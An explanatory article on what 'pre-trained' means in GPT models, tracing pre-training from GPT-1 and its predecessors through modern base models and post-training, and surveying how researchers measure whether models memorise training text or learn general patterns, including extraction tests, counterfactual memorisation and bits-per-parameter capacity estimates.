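# What "Pre-trained" Means in GPT, and Whether Pre-training Stores Text or Learns General Patterns

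## What does "pre-trained" mean in GPT?

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a type of neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI, an American AI company, introduced the first GPT in June 2018, and its chatbot ChatGPT, like most competing chatbots, runs on a later version of that design. "Pre-trained" refers to a long first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material usually follows. People disagree about whether the network mostly stores the text during pre-training or mostly learns general patterns that also apply to text it was not trained on.

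The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues built the vocabulary for the first GPT (now usually called GPT-1) by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours, as they describe in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. After 40,000 merges, a common word is one token and a rare word is several.

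The model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights. A fixed series of calculations uses them to turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The text that drives those changes is the training data. A model with enough parameters may score well on this data just by storing the answers, so researchers keep some data out of training and test on that. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained networks to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using 25,000 labelled reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. One of their networks easily reached a perfect score on the training reviews, but its best version still got 7.24% of the held-out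 reviews wrong. Only the second figure measures generalisation, which is performance on data outside the training set.

### The three words

"Generative" originally described the training. In the older technical sense, a generative model assigns probabilities to the data, in this case text, while a discriminative model only picks a label for it. Radford and colleagues paired "generative pre-training" with "discriminative fine-tuning", and every headline result in their paper is a label, a similarity score or a choice between given answers. But a model that gives probabilities for the next token can also write text if it is run repeatedly, with a token picked and appended each time. Most people now take "generative" to mean that the model can write.

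A transformer is a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central operation, self-attention, lets the computation at each position in a text use information from other positions, weighted according to the text. In a GPT, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could use the token it is being trained to predict.

Other language models are also pre-trained. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google pre-trained *BERT*, a transformer that uses the text on both sides of a word. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and had the model guess the originals. A version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 did better than GPT-1 on a standard set of language tasks, though models like BERT are much less suited to writing text from left to right.

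"Pre-trained" means only that some training came before a later stage. That later stage has changed since 2018, which explains much of the confusion about the word.

### Why anyone trained a model twice

In the 2010s, developers normally built language systems with supervised learning, in which people labelled examples (this review is positive, this sentence contradicts that one) and a network trained on the labels. Labelling took human work, so labelled data was scarce. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) put most task datasets at a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples, although networks kept improving with millions or billions. Raw text was abundant, and pre-training let a network learn as much as possible from it before training on the labelled examples.

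The idea predates its use in language models. In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time, then fine-tuned the resulting weights with a slower procedure. Before then, networks with many layers had generally done no better than networks with one or two, and often worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, thought a reasonable explanation was that training from random starting weights may get stuck near poor solutions.

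In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) used extensive simulations to test several explanations for why pre-training helps. They favoured the explanation that it acts as a regulariser, meaning that it steers training towards solutions that also work on new data, over the explanation that it merely makes a hard optimisation problem easier. In a shorter companion paper with the same title, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) found that with a virtually unlimited stream of training data, it was less clear how much of the benefit came from regularisation and how much from easier optimisation. This early evidence links pre-training with generalisation, but it comes from networks very unlike a GPT, so I would not rely on it heavily.

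The first widespread form of pre-training for language was the word embedding, a list of numbers for each word. A program learns these lists from raw text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, noted that embeddings supply only a model's first layer, and the layers above it still start from random numbers. Each word also has the same list in every sentence. Devlin's slides on *BERT* give the example of "bank", which should get different numbers in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank".

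Dai and Le reused a whole network. They trained an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one step at a time, to predict the next word, and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. On the film reviews, this cut the held-out error from 13.50% to 7.64% according to their table, though the figure in their text is 8.98%. On a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, the same method gave a slightly higher error than no pre-training, 21.7% against 20.3%. More text helped there. When they pre-trained on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, using a related task in which the network reads a text and then reproduces it, the error fell to 16.7%.

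Two systems from early 2018 used the approaches that OpenAI then chose between. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) pre-trained a language model on about 30 million sentences, froze its weights, and fed its internal states into a separate network for each task. Their system, ELMo, improved on strong existing models in all six tasks they tried.

Howard and Ruder kept the pre-trained network and continued training it. Their method, ULMFiT, trained a model to predict the next word, first in 28,595 Wikipedia articles (103 million words) and then in text from the target task, before training it on labelled examples. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many. Howard and Ruder warned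 that fine-tuning too aggressively erases what the model learned in the first stage, so they began by retraining only the top layer and then added the others one by one.

### GPT-1

Radford and colleagues followed the second route but replaced the LSTM with a transformer, arguing that an LSTM captures only short-range structure. They pre-trained the model on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance, because they wanted long unbroken passages. The corpus used for ELMo was about as large, but its compilers had shuffled the sentences, so a model could not learn from it how sentences connect across a page.

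GPT-1 had 12 layers and processed sequences of 512 tokens. Training made 100 passes over the books, so the model saw the same sentences repeatedly, which matters for the later question of verbatim recall.

Fine-tuning then continued training on a labelled dataset, separately for each task. The team added one small output layer and rewrote each task's inputs as continuous sequences of tokens. To determine whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two with a separator and had the new layer classify the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each candidate answer and compared the scores. Three passes over the labelled data were enough in most cases.

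GPT-1 got the best results at the time on 9 of the 12 datasets. It beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points on choosing the right ending for a short story, 5.7 on school reading-comprehension exams, and 1.5 on MultiNLI, a large collection of the sentence pairs just described. It did not beat earlier results on one sentiment dataset, one paraphrase dataset, and RTE, a small inference dataset with 2,490 examples, where it scored 56.0% against an earlier model's 61.7%.

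The team learned more about what pre-training contributes by removing parts of the procedure. In one experiment, they copied over only some of the pre-trained layers before fine-tuning. Each additional layer improved results, by up to 9% on MultiNLI when they transferred the whole network, so pre-training had taught the model more than the word meanings in the bottom layer. In another experiment, they skipped pre-training and trained the same transformer only on the labelled tasks. The average score over eight tasks dropped from 74.7 to 59.9.

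| Task | Labelled training examples | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,500 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 5,700 | 30.9 | 82.0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 108,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 363,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
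| MultiNLI (inference) | 392,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 |

The scores come from Radford and colleagues, and the rounded example counts come from Devlin and colleagues. The average is rough because the rows use different measures (accuracy, correlation, F1), but pre-training helped on every task. STS-B and CoLA fit the usual summary that pre-training helps most where labels are scarce, but the two smallest datasets gained least.

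A pre-trained LSTM averaged 69.1, well above the transformer without pre-training, so in this experiment pre-training raised the score more than the transformer architecture did. Stored passages from unpublished romances also seem unlikely to have supplied the answers to questions about image captions or exam texts. Something more general must have carried over, though we can't tell from these scores what it was, or how much text the model also memorized verbatim.

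### Where the name came from

OpenAI's 2018 paper contains neither the term "generative pre-trained transformer" nor the acronym, though popular accounts often credit it with the term. Its results tables list the model as "Finetuned Transformer LM". The full name does appear in the BERT paper, first released in October 2018 and revised in May 2019, as "Generative Pre-trained Transformer (OpenAI GPT)". The acronym was in use by October 2018, since Shibata's slides *BERT*, dated the 18th of that month, apply "GPT" to OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's competitors or readers may therefore have coined the name, though an earlier use may exist.

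OpenAI had adopted the name by February 2019, when *Better Language Models and Their Implications* introduced "GPT-2 (a successor to GPT)". The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's quest to trademark GPT hits a wall* that the acronym later became so common that the US trademark office refused to register it for OpenAI because it merely describes a kind of software.

The word "generative" describes "pre-training" in the paper's title, but in the acronym, "generative" and "pre-trained" both describe the transformer. This makes pre-training sound like a feature of the model rather than a stage in how it was made.

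### Before what?

In 2018, "pre" meant before fine-tuning on a labelled task. The pre-trained model was an intermediate product that nobody was expected to use without fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues did test it that way, to understand why the method worked. To classify a film review, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Results on such makeshift tests improved steadily as pre-training went on.

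With GPT-2, this side experiment became the main point. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and reported rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering "all without task-specific training". GPT-3 went further. Its users put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text they gave the model, without changing the model's weights. For a while, "pre-trained" was an odd word for these models because no second stage of training had to follow.

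OpenAI then brought back a second stage in a different form. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further changes to the weights. This work led to ChatGPT in November 2022. All training after pre-training is now called post-training, and a model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as if continuing a list of exercises.

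DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a fair example of how models are now trained. Its developers started with a base model they had already pre-trained on general text. They fine-tuned it on a small set of worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuned it again on a broader set of examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Here "pre" means before post-training, which aims to produce a general assistant rather than a model for one labelled task. Because a chatbot's answers reflect both stages, the base model, when it is available, is better evidence of what pre-training alone has taught.

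### What the word does not mean

Pre-training a model is different from programming it. Engineers chose GPT-1's vocabulary, its 12 layers and its training procedure, but they wrote no grammar rules or facts into it. Its weights started as small random numbers. The transformer that scored 59.9 without pre-training had the same design as the one that scored 74.7 with it, so the difference came from the text and not from anything a programmer had specified.

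A pre-trained model can still be trained further. Dai and Le describe pre-training as supplying a starting point, and in BERT and GPT-1, fine-tuning can change every pre-trained weight. ELMo keeps those weights frozen for the final task, so whether to change them is a choice about how to use the model. Later training can add abilities and change behaviour, and Howard and Ruder found that it can also destroy some of what the model had learned.

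A pre-trained model does its work with learned weights and, contrary to a common misreading, does not come with a searchable database of its training text. Radford and colleagues carried only the weights, not the books, from pre-training into fine-tuning. GPT-1 computes each next-token probability from its weights and the text in its input, with no document index or lookup step. Some chatbots can search the web, but a separate program fetches the pages and places them in the model's input. The weights themselves can still hold some passages word for word, and how that happens depends on how training changes the weights.

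## What happens to a model during pre-training?

During pre-training, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and a program then adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions. This process repeats, often more than a million times. The corpus affects the weights only through this process, so both stored passages and general patterns must come from it.

### One training step

The program first splits a sentence such as "The cat sat on the mat." into tokens, roughly one per word plus one for the full stop, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.

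The forward pass then turns these numbers into predictions. In GPT-1, as Radford and colleagues describe it, each token number selects a list of 768 numbers from a table of weights, and the model adds a second list that represents the token's position. The lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary at each position by comparing that position's list with the token's entry in the table. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

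Because each position can use only itself and earlier positions, the model can make a prediction at every point in the sentence in a single pass. It predicts what follows "The", what follows "The cat", and so on, and the right answer in each case is whatever comes next in the text.

The loss for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/1,000 costs about ten. Over a whole text, the loss is

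$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. Radford and colleagues write the same formula without the minus sign and maximise it.

Next, the program works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each individual weight increased slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. In GPT-1, the learning rate was never above 0.00025.

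As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "mat", "roof" and "chair", the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the true next token is "mat". All three scores start at 0, so each token has probability 1/3 and the loss is 1.58 bits. Training programs normally compute the loss with the natural logarithm, which makes the gradient for each score equal to its token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. That gives −2/3 for "mat" and +1/3 for each of the others. A step of size 1 subtracts these values, so the scores become 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

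| | "mat" | "roof" | "chair" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| After one step | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| After two steps | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The second step changes less than the first because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the true token approaches 1.

### How one update affects other texts

The toy example adjusts the scores directly, but training a real model can change only its weights, which the model uses to compute the scores for every text.

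A slightly larger toy model shows the difference. Suppose each token's score is the sum of two weights, one that applies when the text ends in "sat on the" and one that applies when the text mentions a cat. All weights start at 0. One step of size 1 on the cat sentence raises both weights for "mat" to 2/3, and the probability of "mat" in that sentence rises to 0.79. For "The dog sat on the", only the first weight applies, but the probability of "mat" still rises from 0.33 to 0.58, even without any training on sentences about dogs. It rises by the same amount for "The pigeon sat on the", which makes the prediction worse if the true next token is "roof".

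In practice, each update averages the weight changes computed from many passages. GPT-1 trained on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens per update, and recent models use batches of several million tokens. Changes that help with many passages add up in the average, while a change that helps with only one passage contributes little to it. Such a change tends to last only if the passage keeps reappearing in training or if the weights involved matter little for other text.

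### Two ways to lower the loss

The loss on "mat" can fall because the weights reproduce this sentence, or because they capture a pattern that holds for many sentences, for example that a noun usually follows "sat on the" and usually names something that can bear weight. The formula contains only the probability of the true token, so a given probability produces the same loss either way.

Whether recall or a general rule helps more depends on the text. A stranger's phone number follows no rule that would predict its last digits, so only recall can bring the loss on those digits close to zero. For "417 + 268 =", recall helps if the model has seen that exact sum before, while a rule for addition helps with every sum. Most text falls between these two cases.

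The overall loss doesn't show whether a model stored text or learned general patterns either. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.4 for GPT-1 on its corpus of books, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18.4 tokens, which is a loss of about 4.2 bits per token. A model that gave equal probability to 40,000 tokens would have a loss of about 15.3 bits, so training removed about 11 bits per token. Radford and colleagues don't say whether they measured this on held-out books. If they used the training books, part of the improvement could be recall.

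### Why prediction is compression

A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is about the size of the file that the model could compress the text into. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can on average use fewer bits than the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities of the symbols, if those probabilities are the true ones. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit and works with any model that assigns probabilities to the next symbol.

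The sender and the receiver both need a copy of the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the segment for the actual next token, divides it in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. A binary number inside the final segment then identifies the whole text. Well-predicted tokens leave a wider final segment, which needs fewer binary digits. The receiver uses the model to recreate the same segments and recovers each token by checking which segment contains the number.

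*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four letters "AIXI". Its example model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45, and the "I" narrows it to 0.09–0.36. Seven bits are enough to encode all four letters, which would take 32 bits in an ordinary text file. In the toy example above, "mat" takes 1.58 bits before the training step and 0.80 after it. Lowering the loss on a text and shortening its compressed file are therefore the same task.

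Delétang and colleagues then used real models as compressors. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the common compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. But Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of that advantage may come from recall.

The results on images and sound are harder to explain that way. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet it reduced patches of photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%, according to the main results table (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that some website may have contained images or sound written out as text, but they think it unlikely. They attribute the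 results to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of a patch from the part it has already processed, without changing its weights. A small transformer that they trained only on Wikipedia reduced Wikipedia text to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images, so the regularities it had learned were of little use outside Wikipedia.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it makes the compressed gigabyte about 140 times as large as the original. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that avoids sending the weights. The sender compresses each batch of the training corpus with the current model, then trains the model on that batch. The receiver starts with the same program and initial weights, decodes the batch, and makes the same update,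 so both have identical models for the next batch. The size of the compressed corpus is the size of the training program plus the total loss over all batches, with each batch's loss measured before the model trains on it.

The first time a passage appears in training, the model can't lower its loss by recalling it, unless a copy appeared earlier. The loss at that point measures how well the model predicts new text. When the passage appears again, recall can also help, so how often a training run repeats its text matters to the question of whether the model stores text or learns general patterns.

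### What improves first

An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. The easiest improvement is to learn which tokens are common, since that helps a little with nearly every prediction. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) traced this learning in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In a trained model, one combination of its internal numbers encodes how frequent each token is. This combination forms within the first few thousand updates.

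*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models' predictions during training with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. The predictions first moved closer to the single-token frequencies, then to the pair frequencies, and later moved away from both as the models relied on more of the context.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the comparison to n-grams (word sequences) of up to five words. It tested 1,418 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer designs, and found the same progression from shorter to longer n-grams in all of the designs. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities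 the models gave to words.

That figure doesn't show that a language model is a large table of word counts. Michaelov and colleagues used only test sentences that don't occur in the training data, so no model could have looked up a whole sentence. A close correlation also doesn't show how a model computes its predictions, and even a small amount of unexplained variation could make a large difference to the text it writes.

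Some of what a model learns early in training is clearly a rule. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. Attention heads are the separate self-attention operations that run side by side in each layer of a transformer. One head in the pair copies information about the previous token into each position. The other, called an induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. For example, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the pair makes B more likely when A appears again.

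To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues fed models sequences of random tokens, with each sequence repeated. These sequences almost certainly don't appear in the training data, so the model has no stored passage to continue. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together.

In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using long contexts. Their loss was lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits, then stayed there. The change is visible as a bump in the overall loss curve.

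After the transition, a model tested on the opening paragraphs of *Harry Potter* was better at predicting the recurring name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model reproducing a stored copy of the book would have predicted "Potter" correctly.

It is less certain how much in-context learning depends on these heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed them from small models that consist only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models normally never form induction heads, but they began to learn from context once the team changed their design to make such heads possible. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and the team had only about 15 checkpoints for each. Researchers are also still working out when and why the heads form.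 Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form them grows with the square of the context length.

More specific skills come later. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from four model families on 91 small tasks. The models learned copying first, followed by simple operations on strings of letters, picking facts out of a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to, then logic and basic world knowledge, and finally arithmetic in several steps. Tasks that combine two skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, mostly appeared after their parts. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though their training data differed. However, this consistency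 appears only when "learned" means reaching a fixed accuracy, not when it means reaching a fraction of each model's own best score.

### How much text, and how often

GPT-1 trained on its books 100 times, so it had 100 chances to store each sentence. Recent models train on far more text and repeat it far less. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers published both the data and the training recipe, which the companies behind the largest chatbots generally don't do.

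*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main training set of 5.93 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model made one pass over it, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model's batches held about 4 million tokens each, which is consistent with one pass ending at update 1,413,814, the last checkpoint that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists for this stage. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 also made a single pass in its main stage, over about 4 trillion tokens.

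The model saw some documents more than once in a single pass over the training set, because the developers deliberately put some repetition back after removing it. They began with 38.7 billion web documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated stretches of text within the remaining documents brought the total to 9.7 billion. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls such deduplication standard practice, partly because it reduces verbatim memorisation.

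After this cleaning, the developers repeated the text they considered most valuable. They ranked web pages by quality within each topic, discarded the worst, and included the best up to seven times. They limited whole categories of text to roughly four to seven repetitions. The average number of times a source appears is its token count in the training set divided by the number of tokens available from it.

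| Source | Available (billion tokens) | In the training set (billion tokens) | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.7 |

An average below 1 means the developers left out some of the source. Most web pages therefore appeared once or not at all, while a typical page of mathematics appeared four or five times. Even the most repeated pages appeared far less often than the sentences in GPT-1's books.

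After training on the 5.93 trillion tokens, the Olmo 3 base model trained on another 100 billion in a second stage, which the developers call midtraining. This stage repeated some of the better web pages, PDFs and code from the first. It also included exercises with worked solutions, questions with answers, and examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them written by other language models. A good result on a mathematics test can therefore reflect practice on similar problems, even before any post-training.

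Deduplication misses some repetition too. In the last cleaning step, the developers looked only for repeated stretches of at least 500 bytes, about 80 words of English. A proverb, a famous line of verse or a short copyright notice can therefore still appear in many documents, and a model can train on it thousands of times in a single pass through the data. The developers also searched 57 portions of the data separately, so a longer passage may have survived once in each portion.

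## How can stored text be told from a learned pattern, and how much can the weights hold?

When a model finishes a sentence exactly as a training document did, it may have stored the sentence, or the ending may have been predictable. Researchers cannot read passages directly off the weights, so they test the model's behaviour to tell which. These tests define memorisation differently, and each gives odd results in some cases.

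### Text that a prompt can bring out

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt is longer.

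Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) defined memorisation for lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer*, after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over articles that GPT models had reproduced. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means. One such means is extraction, in which a user deliberately prompts the model for the text. A failed extraction is weak evidence that the text wasn't memorised, because a longer prompt or more attempts might have worked.

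Extracting an article from a model is evidence of memorisation only if the output contains part of the article that the prompt didn't supply. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a program that just outputs its prompt. It can produce any article but has memorised none, because the whole article was already in the prompt. The example answers a common objection, that a clever enough prompt can get anything out of anything. The economist Tyler Cowen joked along these lines that toothpicks infringe copyright too, since someone who measured one precisely enough and converted the number into English could find that day's *Times* in it.

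One definition, which Gan and colleagues describe as the "adversarial compression ratio", counts text as memorized only if a much shorter prompt can produce it. However, a short prompt can produce a long output without any recall. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that asks for the word "cat" 1,000 times. They also imagine a training text that asks for 2 to the power 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. If a model outputs those digits, the output alone doesn't show whether it stored or calculated them.

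Ordinary prose has the same problem. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the example "The murder was committed by", which a model may continue with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a continuation $s$ after a prefix $p$ is

$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \times \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

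The first factor is large when the continuation is common whatever precedes it, and the second is large when this particular prefix makes it much more likely. Tiwari and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if the continuation is likely after its own prefix and much more likely there than after random prefixes from the training data.

Of the passages that the usual extraction test labels as memorised, between 55% and 90% failed this test for the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested. About 40% failed even in a dataset built for extraction research, in which each passage occurs only once in the training data. These percentages depend on the cutoff for "much more likely", so they aren't a fixed error rate for extraction tests, but they suggest that a raw count of extractable passages can overstate memorisation by a lot.

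### Training with and without the text

A more direct approach is to train the model again without the passage and see what changes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is a model trained on that subset, and $M$ is the share of the tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first average is over subsets that contain $x$, and the second is over subsets that don't. A model that can calculate 2 to the power 100 or repeat "cat" gets the text right in both cases, so the score is close to zero.

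Retraining once for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues used the same set of models to score every document in a dataset. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not, which was enough to score it.

The highest scores mostly went to unusual text, such as tables, passages in several languages and writing in capitals. For one news item in capitals, models trained on it predicted an extra 65% of its tokens correctly. The difference was under 4% for a notice about new stock options, which a website had generated from a template by changing the company name and the prices. The hardest texts also scored low, because even models trained on them had not learned them.

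This definition can miss memorized text that is repeated in the training data. If 1,000 documents contain the same poem, removing one leaves 999 for every model to learn from, so the score is near zero even if all the models can recite the poem. Zhang and colleagues intended this because they were looking for rare information that a model picked up from a single document, but the score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the poem is in the weights.

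Removing every exact copy might not solve this either. Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from training texts that only partly overlap with it.

The score is also an average over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure rather than any one finished model. No one will train a commercial chatbot hundreds of times to find out what one copy has stored.

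### Counting stored bits

Morris and colleagues wanted a measure that works on a single finished model. They start from the link between prediction and compression: a model that has stored something about a text can encode it in fewer bits. Part of this saving comes from general knowledge of the language, so they subtract that part with the help of a second model, called the reference. What remains is unintended memorisation, which they estimate as

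$$\text{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

Suppose the reference model needs 160 bits to encode a passage and the model under test needs 100. The model under test then holds 60 bits of unintended memorisation about the passage. If it needs 200 bits instead, the result is zero, because an encoder with both models would use the reference. A reference that is good at arithmetic needs few bits to encode the answer to 2 to the power 100, so a model that gets it right scores close to zero for unintended memorisation.

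The result depends heavily on the reference model. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included everything the tested model had seen. If both models had stored the same famous poem word for word, the formula would give zero, and the poem would wrongly count as general knowledge. A reference model that was bad at arithmetic would make a correct calculation look like a stored answer.

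Neither error can occur with random data. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each string carries 704. No rule predicts the tokens, so the best possible reference gives them all equal probability. A trained model that encodes the strings in fewer bits must have stored information about those particular strings.

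The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They stored small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 36,000 of the strings.

Across models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual results between 2.86 and 3.94 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used very little of the extra precision for storage. Morris and colleagues also varied string length and vocabulary size, and their estimate predicted the stored total with an average error below 2%.

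They describe the figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most. Reaching it also took a lot of repetition. Each training run processed about two billion strings, which is roughly 256 passes over the largest dataset of 8 million. Even then, one model stored only about 55% as much from that dataset as it had from smaller ones. The experiment therefore shows how much repeated training can store in the weights, but not whether one pass over a large corpus would store as much.

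### Other estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on invented facts instead of random tokens. They made up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. A birth city chosen from 200 carries 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 carries 16. The facts about each person total about 47 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

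The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. In most of these experiments, the biographies varied in wording and order, so each exposure stated the fact in a new way. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that this isn't word-for-word memorisation, since models can use facts learned this way to answer questions. They also found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training didn't reduce capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

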